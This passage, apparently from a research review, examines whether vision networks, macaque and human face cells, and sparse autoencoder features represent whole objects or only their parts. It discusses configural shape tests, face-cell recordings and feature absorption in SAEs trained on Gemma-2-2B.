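The results only partly fit the argument from prediction. If filling in missing parts teaches a network about wholes, networks trained only to do that should score well. The 86 models included masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing blanked-out patches, but the top scorers were DINOv2 models and models trained with language, such as SigLIP, which doesn't learn by filling in patches. So a network can learn to use arrangement without reconstruction, and reconstruction doesn't appear to be the most effective way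 to teach it.

### Why shape bias measures something else

Researchers previously measured how much networks use shape by showing them pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The usual score, shape bias, is the share of answers that match the shape, among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People choose the shape about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture 70 to 80% of the time.

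Shape bias can rise without the network representing shape any better. Suppose a network gives the shape's category for 20 pictures out of 100, the texture's category for 60, and something else for the rest. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. If further training makes it worse at recognising textures, so that it gives the texture's category for only 10 pictures, its shape bias rises to 20/30, or 67%, even though it still recognises the shape in only 20.

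Something like this seems to happen in practice. Doshi and colleagues examined three methods of raising shape bias, including training networks on pictures with randomised textures. All three raised it substantially but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. Erasing the background texture from the test pictures, without changing the networks, raised the bias about as much as retraining with randomised textures did.

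Shape bias is also a poor test of whether a network uses arrangement, because it doesn't distinguish the outline of a whole object from short stretches of that outline. A network could classify the image as a cat by detecting only the points of the cat's ears. Across the 86 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

### Restricting what each patch can draw on

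A vision transformer uses attention to move information between patches of the image. In each block, every patch takes in information from the others, in proportions the network computes. The researchers blocked some of these connections to test how far information has to travel for the network to solve an anagram.

DINOv2-B/14 divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. After training, the researchers limited where each patch could get information from in a chosen block. Under "attend inside", it could use only patches within one or two steps of it, and under "attend outside", only patches farther away. One special vector, which summarises the whole image for the classifier, could still use everything.

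When patches in the middle blocks could receive information only from their neighbours, the summary vector changed considerably and the configural shape score fell sharply. Cutting patches off from their neighbours had little or no effect. An anagram tile is between four and five patches wide, so a patch that receives information only from patches up to two steps away gets most of it from its own tile. In the supervised ViT-B/16, the summary vector depended less on distant patches.

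However, the two conditions remove very different amounts of information. Of the 256 patches, 13 are within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. Attending only inside this range therefore leaves about 5% of the patches available, while attending only outside it leaves about 95%. Some of the damage could come from losing so many patches, regardless of their distance. A better control would let each patch attend to 13 distant patches.

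A separate analysis supports the same conclusion without blocking anything. Doshi and colleagues compared how similar a model's activations were for anagram pairs, which share tiles but show different animals, and for pairs that show the same animal in different tiles. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with language, shared tiles made the activations more similar. A shared animal began to increase similarity just past the middle layers, and by the last layers shared tiles made no difference. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.67% on the anagrams, shared tiles affected similarity more than a shared animal did throughout the network.

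In a follow-up, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) separated each patch's activations into information about the patch's position and information about its content. In the high-scoring models, position information survived into deeper layers, where the network can still combine it with content information. The score collapsed when the influence of other patches was removed throughout the middle blocks. The follow-up comes from the same group and uses the same anagrams, so it explains the original result more than it replicates it.

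### Outlines with gaps

A different test suggests that most networks still fall well short of people at recognising objects from fragmented outlines. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on objects shown as full-colour pictures, as outlines, and as outlines broken into fragments, with varying numbers of fragments left out. People still recognised half the objects when only 35% of the fragments remained, while most models did poorly.

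*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* describes a similar task with 12 possible answers, so chance accuracy was about 8%. People and networks made no mistakes on the full-colour pictures. On the fragmented ones, people's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on how much was missing, and most networks scored only slightly above chance.

These results don't contradict the anagram results. In an anagram, neighbouring tiles form continuous outlines, and each tile contains a lot of detail. A fragmented outline has neither, so a network must link short, nearly identical lines across gaps. A network could represent where a wolf's ears belong relative to its snout and still fail to detect the ears when they are drawn as scattered dashes.

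### Arrangement without a feature for it

The anagrams rule out the strongest form of the parts view for at least SigLIP and DINOv2, which don't recognise objects just by checking which small parts are present. The parts view still fairly describes much of what older networks trained on labels do, although Farahat and colleagues showed that even these can learn to use arrangement when the images require it.

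It is less clear how much of the object these networks take in at once. A wolf's head might occupy four of the 16 tiles, and a network that could recognise the head without any information about how it joined the body could still classify both pictures in many pairs. The BagNet-33 result rules out only explanations based on cues up to 33 pixels across, about half the width of a tile. The masking experiment shows that information travels more than two patches, or 28 pixels, but not that it has to cross the whole animal. Features of intermediate size, built from several tiles in the right order, would account for both results. Researchers could test this with BagNets whose units cover 100 or 150 pixels.

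A high score also doesn't show that any single feature depends on the arrangement of a whole object. A network could have one unit for wheels near the bottom of the picture, another for windows near the top, and a classifier that adds up their activations. If the wheels and windows were swapped, neither unit would activate, and the network would no longer classify the picture as a car. The network uses arrangement, but each unit responds to only one part in one place, so it would be wrong to label either unit "car". A network with Olah and colleagues' car neuron would pass the same test because that single neuron combines wheels below with windows above. Doshi and colleagues scored the answers of entire networks and compared the activations of entire layers, so their results fit both kinds of network equally well.

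## Do cells in the visual brain respond to faces or to parts of faces?

A network can use the arrangement of an object's parts even if each of its units responds to only one part in one place. The same may be true of the brain. The best-studied case is face cells, which respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. In macaque monkeys, many of these cells lie in the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the temporal lobe that supports object recognition. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes six face patches in each half of the brain, each with a large concentration of these cells. Despite their name, face cells may respond to something that most faces contain, such as dark round spots, rather than to whole faces.

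### Seeing a face as a whole

People's perception of a face depends on more than its separate parts. In *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026) gave 202 young adults several standard tests of this effect. In the part-whole task, participants saw a face for one second and then chose which of two images matched it. Sometimes the choices were two whole faces that differed only in, say, the nose, and sometimes they were just the two noses. Only the nose distinguished the choices in both cases, but people chose correctly 77.7% of the time with whole faces and 67.6% with isolated features. The usual explanation is that people merge the features into a whole, so a different nose makes the entire face look different.

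In the inversion task, participants matched a face seen from the front to one of three faces seen from an angle. They were right 78.6% of the time when the faces were upright and 53.6% when they were upside down; guessing would give 33%. Turning a picture upside down doesn't change its parts or the distances between them. But inversion also makes other objects somewhat harder to recognise, so the drop in accuracy is less direct evidence that people see faces as wholes.

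The third demonstration is the Thatcher illusion, which Jacob and colleagues looked for in networks. In this illusion, a face with flipped eyes and mouth looks grotesque only when the face is upright. The usual explanation is that turning a face upside down disrupts people's perception of how its parts relate to one another. Utz and Carbon (2016), in *Is the Thatcher Illusion Modulated by Face Familiarity?*, call that explanation prominent but controversial.

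The part-whole effect could also come from memory, because participants study whole faces and people generally remember things better when the test resembles what they studied. McKone, Aimola Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing*, recommend repeating the task with inverted faces, which should also show the effect if memory causes it. In the earlier studies they review, the part-whole effect for inverted faces averages about zero, so memory doesn't explain the upright effect in those studies. But one of their own experiments produced an effect with inverted faces, so the task isn't always a pure measure of holistic perception.

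"Holistic" may also cover more than one process. Leong and colleagues tested the composite effect, in which the top half of one person's face seems to belong to someone new when joined to another person's bottom half. People with larger inversion and part-whole effects tended to remember faces better (correlations of 0.39 and 0.31), but the size of the composite effect was unrelated to face memory.

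### Objects that look like faces

If face cells underlie this kind of perception, breaking up the arrangement of a face's parts should eliminate the cells' preference for it. Real faces make this hard to test, because an eye is evidence of a face wherever it appears. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, used photographs of objects in which people see faces. The "eye" might be an egg yolk or a hole in a leather belt, which doesn't suggest a face by itself.

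The researchers recorded from 371 sites in the central and anterior inferotemporal cortex of eight macaques. The monkeys saw 100 objects with illusory faces and 100 matched controls, objects of the same kind without the illusion. For each site, the researchers calculated d′, the difference between its average responses to two sets of images, measured in standard deviations. They counted a site as face-selective if its d′ for real faces over other objects was above 1.

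These face-selective sites also preferred illusory faces to the controls, with an average d′ of 0.30 in the central region and 0.53 in the anterior one. The more strongly a site preferred real faces, the more it tended to prefer illusory ones. Taken alone, these results are consistent with cells that detect anything that looks like a face.

But the cells' responses had little to do with how face-like a picture looked to people. Volunteers rated 200 illusory faces from 0 ("cannot see a face") to 10 ("easily see a face"). Their ratings explained about 0% of the variance in the responses of face-selective sites in the central region and about 2% in the anterior region. Combining the sites helped only slightly. A weighted sum of all the responses in the central region explained 2.5% of the variance in the ratings, and one for the anterior region explained 6.7%, although the data were reliable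 enough for these sums to explain up to 61% and 78%.

Sharma and colleagues then cut each picture into quarters and either shuffled them or showed them one at a time. The table shows the d′ for these versions as a share of the d′ for the intact pictures. For people, the researchers calculated d′ from new ratings of the same 34 illusory faces and their controls.

| Pictures | Central sites | Anterior sites | People |
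|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| Only the quarters with "eyes", shown singly | 75% | 78% | 16% |

Shuffling the faces lowered people's average rating from 7.2 to 1.8. Some people raised this average by mentally reassembling the pictures. Those who said they never did this rated the shuffled faces at 0.9, about the same as ordinary objects.

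The "eye" quarters alone preserved most of the cells' preference. The other quarters preserved 43% of it in the central region and at most 15% in the anterior one. Shuffling weakened the cells' preference for illusory faces, but it also weakened this preference at sites that weren't face-selective, by about as much in the anterior region. Most of the loss therefore doesn't seem to come from breaking a specifically face-like arrangement. The researchers estimated that the overall arrangement contributed at most 20 to 25%.

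They also fitted a model to each site's responses to ordinary objects, leaving out real and illusory faces. The model predicted which sites would prefer illusory faces, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 in the two regions. The cells apparently respond to general features, such as certain shapes and contrasts, that are more common in faces and in objects that resemble them.

The main weakness of the comparison is that it compares monkeys' cells with people's ratings. Monkeys look longer at illusory faces than at other objects, but they also tend to look at small round things, so they may not be seeing faces. However, *Face neurons in human visual cortex* reports similar results in people, with face-selective cells in one visual area also responding to face-like objects and to faces with scrambled features. Another limitation is that each recording site in the monkeys picked up several neighbouring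 cells, so the recordings could have missed a few cells that needed the full arrangement of features.

### Exchanging eyes and mouths

Some cells in the anterior face patches seem even more selective, responding to particular individuals. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, tested whether these cells respond to the whole individual. They cut photographs of ten monkeys into eyes, mouth, outer face and body, and recombined the parts into realistic images of new monkeys. For example, ten pairs of eyes and ten mouths made 100 inner faces.

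This design separates the effect of each part from the effect of their combination. If a cell responded only to one monkey's eyes together with the same monkey's mouth, its response to the pair would be larger than their separate effects would predict, which statisticians call an interaction. One cell responded only to pictures with monkey 4's mouth. The choice of mouth explained 47% of the variance in its responses, the choice of eyes 1%, and the interaction 1%.

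Most of the 208 face-selective cells showed a similar pattern, though the preferred part varied. Interactions between parts explained very little. In a further experiment, the researchers transplanted eyes into pictures of different monkeys in different scenes. Cells that preferred a particular pair of eyes still preferred it, even when the eyes made up only 0.3% of the picture.

These cells could easily get too broad a label, just as a wheel feature could be labeled a car feature if every car in the collection shows its wheels. In the original ten photographs, monkey 9's eyes appear only with the rest of monkey 9, so a cell that responds to those eyes would look like a detector for monkey 9. The researchers could tell an eye detector from a monkey detector only because they made pictures in which the eyes and the rest of the monkey did not appear together.

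The experiment is a weaker test of whether cells respond to arrangement, because the recombined faces had their eyes and mouths in the usual places. The part called "eyes" also included the eyebrows, the forehead and the surrounding skin. A cell could depend on the distance between the eyes, which is a matter of arrangement, and still count as responding to a single part.

### Adding up the parts

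If parts contribute separately, a cell's response to an object should be the sum of its responses to the parts. Pramod and Arun (2017), in *Symmetric Objects Become Special in Perception Because of Generic Computations in Neurons*, tested this with simple shapes instead of faces. They joined seven parts in every combination on the left and right of a stem, which made 49 objects, and recorded from 180 cells in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. Their model of each cell was

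response = constant + effect of the left part + effect of the right part

The model's fitted responses had an average correlation of 0.68 with the observed ones. But the model uses 12 independent part effects to fit 49 responses, so the correlation would be about 0.5 even if the responses were random.

A better test is whether the model predicts new trials. Pramod and Arun fitted it to the odd-numbered trials and found that, in the more reliable cells, it predicted the even-numbered trials about as well as the raw odd-numbered responses did. They conclude that adding up parts explains nearly all the systematic variation. Matching the raw responses is a slightly lenient standard, because they are noisy too. The two halves of the data correlated at only about 0.5, and a perfect prediction would correlate with either half at √0.5, or about 0.71. Adding up parts therefore describes these cells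 well, but the parts may also interact to some extent.

Cells that only add up their responses to an object's parts can still make some whole objects, such as symmetric ones, stand out in perception, even if no cell detects symmetry. Suppose a population of cells responds to part A with a and to part B with b, and has the same preferences on both sides of an object. The symmetric objects AA and BB then produce 2a and 2b, while AB produces a + b, exactly halfway between them. As a result, the responses to objects with mixed parts are closer together than the responses to symmetric objects. Pramod and Arun found this difference in the cells and in how quickly people could tell the objects apart. People were also faster to judge an object symmetric when it stood out more from the others. The correlation between how much it stood out and response time was −0.89 across seven objects, and −0.41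 across 32 objects in a second experiment.

The same mechanism can't explain why a rearranged face stops looking like a face. A population of cells with the same preferences on both sides responds identically to two parts in either order, AB or BA. It can distinguish the two orders only if some cells respond to a part differently depending on its position, or respond to combinations of parts.

### Cells that need the whole face

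Other recordings suggest that such cells exist. *Invariant visual object recognition* (Robinson and Rolls, 2015) cites experiments in which many inferotemporal cells responded to whole objects but not to their parts shown alone or scrambled. *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone, 2009) describes cells in a middle face patch as both part-based and holistic. These cells were tuned to the geometry of facial features, but the strength of this tuning depended on whether a whole, upright face was present.

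Similar evidence comes from a 2011 study of 185 cells in the human amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe, described in The Transmitter's *Cognition and behavior*. About half responded to intact faces or to portions of faces, and 36 responded to intact faces but not to individual features. The amygdala is not part of the visual cortex, so these cells may combine information that visual cells supply separately. The brain imaging study *Distinct representations of configural and part information across multiple face-selective regions* found that responses in the amygdala depended mainly on how the parts of a face were arranged, while the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responded strongly as long as either the arrangement or the natural-looking parts remained.

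Different methods may explain some of the disagreement. Scrambling a face into many small pieces can destroy the eyes, whereas cutting it into quarters usually leaves them intact. Researchers also differ in what they count as a response. Sharma and colleagues compared shuffled illusory faces with shuffled controls, because shuffling lowers responses to all kinds of pictures. A cell that responds very weakly to a shuffled face could be counted as no longer responding in one study and still show a preference for faces in another.

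But the cells also seem to differ in what they respond to. *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons* reports a search for the image fragments that best explained the responses of small groups of face cells. Some of these fragments matched a local part of the face, while others matched a face-like layout, such as two eyes above a mouth.

Waidmann and colleagues suggest three ways in which perception could be holistic even if anterior face cells respond to parts. The cells might represent the arrangement of the parts through the relative timing of their spikes, which average firing rates don't capture. Other regions that receive their signals might combine the parts. Or the middle face patches, where Freiwald and colleagues found sensitivity to the whole face, might be responsible for much of the holistic perception. These suggestions are compatible, and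 the first is a form of the view that many units together represent the whole.

### A code that changes within a tenth of a second

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* that many face cells change what they respond to during a single presentation of an image. The experiments with illusory and recombined faces treat a cell as though it responds to the same thing throughout. Shi, Bi and colleagues recorded from two face patches in three macaques while the animals looked at more than 1,000 human faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds.

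The researchers described each picture with 60 numbers taken from a late layer of AlexNet. They then modelled each cell's response as

r = c · f

where f is the list of numbers for the picture and c holds the weights that best predict the cell's response. These weights define the cell's preferred axis, a direction in the space of picture features along which its response increases. If a cell uses one code for everything, its axis should be the same whether researchers calculate it from faces or from other objects.

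The two axes were unrelated when averaged over 50 to 220 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions. Shi and colleagues then repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows and found a sequence.

From about 50 to 100 milliseconds, the face and object axes of the cells in the middle patch roughly agreed, and both pointed towards faces. The cells responded more strongly to any picture with more of the features that distinguish faces from other objects, which makes this early code useful for detecting a face. The object axes stayed the same throughout, but at about 100 milliseconds the face axes changed in less than 20 milliseconds. In 62% of the cells, they reversed direction along the two main dimensions of the space. By 120 to 140 milliseconds, the cells had become sensitive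 to new details that varied from cell to cell, such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the chin.

The late code is better for telling faces apart. Shi and colleagues reconstructed the faces from the cells' responses and checked whether another network could identify them. With enough cells, reconstructions from the late responses were more accurate than those from the early ones. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, which is good evidence that the code had changed rather than just become stronger. The reversal makes sense for this purpose, because properties that all faces share don't help identify a particular one.

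A strong response alone doesn't trigger the switch. Pictures of animal bodies with the faces removed excited the cells more than some faces did, but the code didn't change. The switch also happened in the middle patch before it happened in the anterior patch, so feedback from the anterior patch can't have caused it in the middle patch. The researchers think local connections between cells cause the switch, and they showed in a small simulation that inhibition between neighbouring cells can reverse an axis.

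Suppose a cell fires 60 times a second for wide faces and 40 for narrow ones in the early period, and the reverse in the late period. If the two periods are equally long, the cell averages 50 for both kinds of face. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that the cell is insensitive to face width, although its firing rate differs between wide and narrow faces in both periods.

This matters for the illusory faces, because Sharma and colleagues averaged each site's response over 150 milliseconds. Shi and colleagues also found that illusory faces produced a weaker switch than human and monkey faces. Egg yolks and belt holes may therefore matter mainly to the early, general code, while the later code for real faces could depend more on the whole face. Researchers could test this by measuring the switch for real faces with rearranged parts.

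The switch might also help explain the part-whole effect. Cells in the face patches become sensitive to details such as the distance between the eyes only after the picture has triggered the face-specific code, so their response to the eyes depends on whether the picture shows a face. But the monkeys only looked at the pictures, so the experiment doesn't link the switch to what they perceived.

### Labels for cells and labels for artificial units

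People chose the illusory faces in these experiments because they saw faces in them, but the cells may have responded for a different reason. Shi and colleagues describe one way to rely less on human categories. When a monkey sees a face, the cells that respond most strongly at first tend to respond less strongly later, relative to the others. Researchers can use this change in ranking to tell whether a face patch processes a single picture as a face, without sorting the pictures first.

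Face cells are only a partial guide to artificial units. A unit in AlexNet gives one number for each picture, so it has no early and late codes to confuse. When Shi and colleagues calculated face and object axes for AlexNet's units, the two were correlated, as expected for units with a single fixed axis. A feature in a language model, however, takes a new value at each word, and averaging those values over a text could similarly hide a change.

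Brains and networks also develop their detectors differently. Convolutional networks copy each filter's weights to every position, which Robinson and Rolls consider biologically implausible. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* reports that these networks account for the tuning of cells in anterior face patches but not in middle ones.

Artificial units are much easier to test than brain cells. A cell's response to the same picture varies between showings, and researchers can record from only a small sample of cells. Waidmann and colleagues needed one to two weeks to show a monkey 1,350 images at least ten times each. A network can process that many images in seconds, and researchers can measure every unit's response exactly. They therefore have less reason to accept a label checked only against ordinary examples.

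## Are the fragments in the network or in the tool that finds them?

An SAE feature is part of the SAE, not the network it describes. If a neuron labelled "car" misses every car without visible wheels, the gap is in the network. But if an SAE feature has the same gap, the network may lack a signal for the whole concept, or it may have one that the SAE has broken up. SAE training can split a concept that needs several dimensions, such as the months, into narrow slices. It can also leave gaps in a feature for a concept that has a single direction.

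### How the sparsity penalty leaves a gap

The loss that SAE training minimises, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, doesn't measure how well features match concepts. If two sets of features rebuild the activations equally well, training favours the set with the smaller penalty, whether or not its features are easier to name.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how this penalty affects features for a word's first letter, which anyone can check. Suppose 250 of 1,000 words start with S, and 50 of those are the word "short". The network represents "starts with S" with a direction s and "short" with a direction h, which are perpendicular and each have length 1. Its activation is s + h for "short" and s for the other S words.

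The obvious solution has one feature for each direction. The S feature has the value 1 on 250 words, and the "short" feature has the value 1 on the 50 of them that are "short", so the penalty adds up to 300. But because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can point the "short" feature along s + h instead. With a value of √2 (about 1.41), this feature rebuilds "short" by itself, so the S feature can be zero on those 50 words. The penalty falls to 200 + 50 × 1.41, or about 271, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

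The encoder can produce this pattern by subtraction. If the S feature's encoder weights are s − h, its value is 1 on the other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Its sensitivity to words that start with S is then 200/250, or 0.80. Every word that activates it starts with S, so someone who looked only at those words would find nothing wrong with the label.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. They proved that it lowers the loss in a setting like this. They also trained a small SAE with the same proportions on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when the specific feature appeared independently of the general one, but learned the solution with the gap when the specific feature appeared only with the general one.

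They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers prompted it to give the first letter of single tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads. One SAE feature from layer 3 looked like a detector for S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, was 0.81. Precision is the share of a feature's responses that are correct. For comparison, the wheel feature in the invented collection of 1,000 images has an F1 of 0.86 for "car". The S feature was active on most S words but stayed at zero on "short", where a feature for variants of that word was active instead.

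The "short" feature was only slightly aligned with the direction a probe had found for "starts with S". Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.12, about a fifth of the S feature's. But the "short" feature's value was about five times as large as the S feature's when active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off lowered the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature. Once the researchers had removed the S direction from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The network therefore used the information that "short" starts with S, although the feature labelled "starts with S" was at zero.

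### Splitting, absorption and composite features

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace one broad feature. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L". Each feature fires on the tokens its label describes, so a researcher who wants every L word can combine the two. With absorption, a researcher can't tell from the label which words are missing, and those words may be spread over dozens of other features.

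A composite feature joins two properties that can each occur without the other, like the "red triangle" feature in Smith's example. It lowers the penalty in the same way, because one feature with a value of 1.41 replaces two with values of 1. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and an "Einstein" feature split into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

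To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues train a probe for each letter. They then find the SAE features that best detect that letter, adding another feature if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that ordinary splitting doesn't count as absorption. Next, they collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these features are zero. A token counts as absorbed if one other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and points at least slightly along the probe's direction.

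absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe classifies correctly

The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed information or the main feature responds only weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to a later position in the text. Even so, the researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other people. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once.

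In real SAEs, a feature that absorbs tokens from a general one may only partly overlap with it, rather than being a specific case of it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined a feature for tokens starting with S that missed 682 of the S tokens in their test set. Other features had absorbed 486 of these, and a single feature accounted for 306. That feature responded to "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens that activated it began with S.

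Zhang and colleagues report that 99.99% of absorbing features are neither broader nor narrower than the feature they absorb from. This figure is less informative than it looks because an absorbing feature is active where the general feature is at zero. The words that activate it therefore can't mostly be words that also activate the general feature, even when one concept includes the other. Better evidence is that about half of the tokens that activate absorbing features don't start with the letter.

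### Checking features against new examples

The first-letter experiments work because researchers know which words belong to the concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test that needs neither a known concept nor a label. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, including ten from among those that activated it most strongly. They then had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, use these passages to write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's score is the share of the new texts that activate it. For example, a feature for watermelons should respond to a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest.

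They left out written descriptions because, with a description, a low score could mean either that the feature misses cases or that the description is too broad. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some of the descriptions were too general.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most of the features tested did well. Of the 1,347 that an automatic test rated highly interpretable, 82 (about 6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. Interpretability correlated only weakly with the new score (0.24), so a feature that is easy to name can still be unreliable.

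A low score could also mean that the language model had written poor examples. To check this, people compared new passages with a feature's activating passages, without knowing where the new ones came from. The new passages included 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature. People judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature, and rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. Most of the failures therefore seem to be real, although a feature might respond reliably to a detail that people don't notice, in which case any label they gave it would be too broad.

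Average scores fell as SAEs got larger, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same decline in seven kinds of SAE. At a given size, SAEs that used more features at once scored higher. Absorption is also worse in larger SAEs and in those that use fewer features at once, so it may cause some of the misses, but the test doesn't identify their causes.

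These scores describe a minority of features. The researchers excluded any feature that activated fewer than 15 times in two million tokens. They also excluded features that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples, since failing to respond to a new short text would then mean little. These rules removed 51% of the features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. The remaining features are biased towards common and simple ones, which may be easier to detect reliably.

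A high score also doesn't show that a feature covers the concept in its label. If all 15 passages about cars mention wheels, the new texts probably will too, and a wheel feature labelled "car" could score 100%. The test can only reveal gaps among cases that resemble the examples.

### Concepts as sets

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, so that they can compare the two directly. They distinguish three grades of match.

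A feature *detects* a concept if it responds to every case of it. This alone is a weak requirement, because a feature that responded to all 1,000 images in the invented collection would detect "car" and every other concept in it. A feature *separates* a concept if it also stays at zero on every other input in the data, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 1. *Approximation* also covers possible activations that no input in the data produces. A wheel feature could separate cars from everything else in a collection without bicycles, but it would still respond to bicycles if someone added them. It would score worse on approximation if the evaluation included such cases.

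Whether a single feature can separate a concept depends on where the concept's cases lie in activation space. A feature with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary and at zero on the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single feature of this kind can separate a concept C from the remaining data D exactly when

Conv(C) ∩ cl(Conv(D)) = ∅

Conv(C) is the convex hull of C, which contains every weighted average of points in C. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Cl means that the second region includes the edge of its hull, and ∅ means that the two regions share no points.

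To prove this, suppose a feature separates C from D but some point lies in both hulls. That point is an average of points in C, which are all on the active side, so it must be on the active side too. But it is also an average of points in D, or a limit of such averages, which puts it on the other side, a contradiction. Conversely, if the hulls don't meet, we can find the closest pair of points between them and put the boundary halfway.

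Three positions on a line are enough to show the possible cases. If cars lie at 1 and bicycles at 2 and 3, one feature with a cut-off at 1.5 separates them. If cars lie at 2 and bicycles at 1 and 3, separating them takes two features, one active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, and an image shows a car when both are active. If cars lie at 1 and 3 and bicycles at 2, no set of features that must all be active can separate them, because any feature with a single cut-off that is active at both 1 and 3 is also active at 2.

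Combining features helped in practice too. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, one SAE's best single feature had an F1 score of 0.405, but requiring seven features to be active together raised the score to 0.887. Each of the seven detected the concept poorly by itself, but each excluded different neighbouring concepts.

A linear probe also divides activation space with a flat boundary. If a probe separates a concept perfectly, a ReLU feature with the same weights and threshold would too. If an SAE has no such feature, the reason must therefore be its training rather than the geometry. The theorems show which features are possible, but training favors only those that help the SAE reconstruct activations sparsely.

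Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the vision model DINOv3's activations for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier trained with labels on the original activations | 0.998 |
| Best combination of features from a Top-K SAE | 0.897 |
| Best combination of features from a ReLU SAE | 0.752 |

A Top-K SAE keeps only the K largest feature values on each input and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising their total size. The researchers point out that the classifier had more supervision than the SAEs. It adjusted its weights to fit the labels, while the SAEs learned without labels and the researchers used them only to choose among the finished features. They also scored the classifier on the images it had learned from. The comparison therefore shows that the classes are easy to read from the original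 activations, but it exaggerates how much the SAEs lose.

### When the tool is at fault

If a probe can read a concept from the network's activations when the SAE's feature for it is at zero, the network contains the information and the SAE has failed to collect it in one feature. Zhang and colleagues provide good evidence for this explanation for first letters. They tested SAEs with different values of K on the same tokens and layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table describes the main feature for each letter in the SAEs with about 65,000 features.

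| Features active per token (K) | Tokens absorbed | Precision | F1 | Letters for which it is active on at least half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 |

The network is identical in all three rows, so the change in absorption must come from the SAE. Similarly, the gap in Peng and colleagues' feature for the initial letter "a" disappeared when the SAE could use more features at once. But with a larger K, the main feature also responds to many other letters. None of these settings produces a clean feature for a letter, although a linear probe on the same activations identified the first letter of 95.8% of new tokens.

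The SAEs' own calculations support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues examined SAEs that keep only the 20 largest feature values (K = 20), looking at tokens on which a specific feature was active and the letter's main feature was not. Before the SAE discarded the smaller values, the main feature had a positive value on 85 to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12% for a random feature. The encoder had usually detected some evidence of the letter, but the limit on active features removed it.

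The main objection to this argument is that a probe can build a concept from separate cues. Suppose a network has one direction for wheels and another for headlights, but none for cars. A probe trained to find cars can add the two directions, and it will succeed on every car that shows either part. An SAE with separate features for wheels and headlights would then describe the network correctly, because only the probe would represent the whole car.

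Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on Imagenette without any photographs of the tench, a fish that is one of the ten classes, and then looked for combinations of features that would detect it. The best combination from a Top-K SAE reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single feature when the training images included tench. The SAE trained without tench had no images from which to learn a tench feature, but its features for other things were enough to detect much of the class. Detecting a concept with a combination of features, or with a probe, is therefore poor evidence that a model has a separate representation of it.

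Testing the probe on new examples doesn't necessarily show that it learned one general cue for words starting with "s". Chanin and colleagues divided their tokens at random, so words starting with "sh" could appear in both the training and the test set. A probe that had learned separate cues for "sh", "st" and "sn" would still do well. Leaving all the "sh" words out of training and then checking whether the probe recognised "short" would be more informative.

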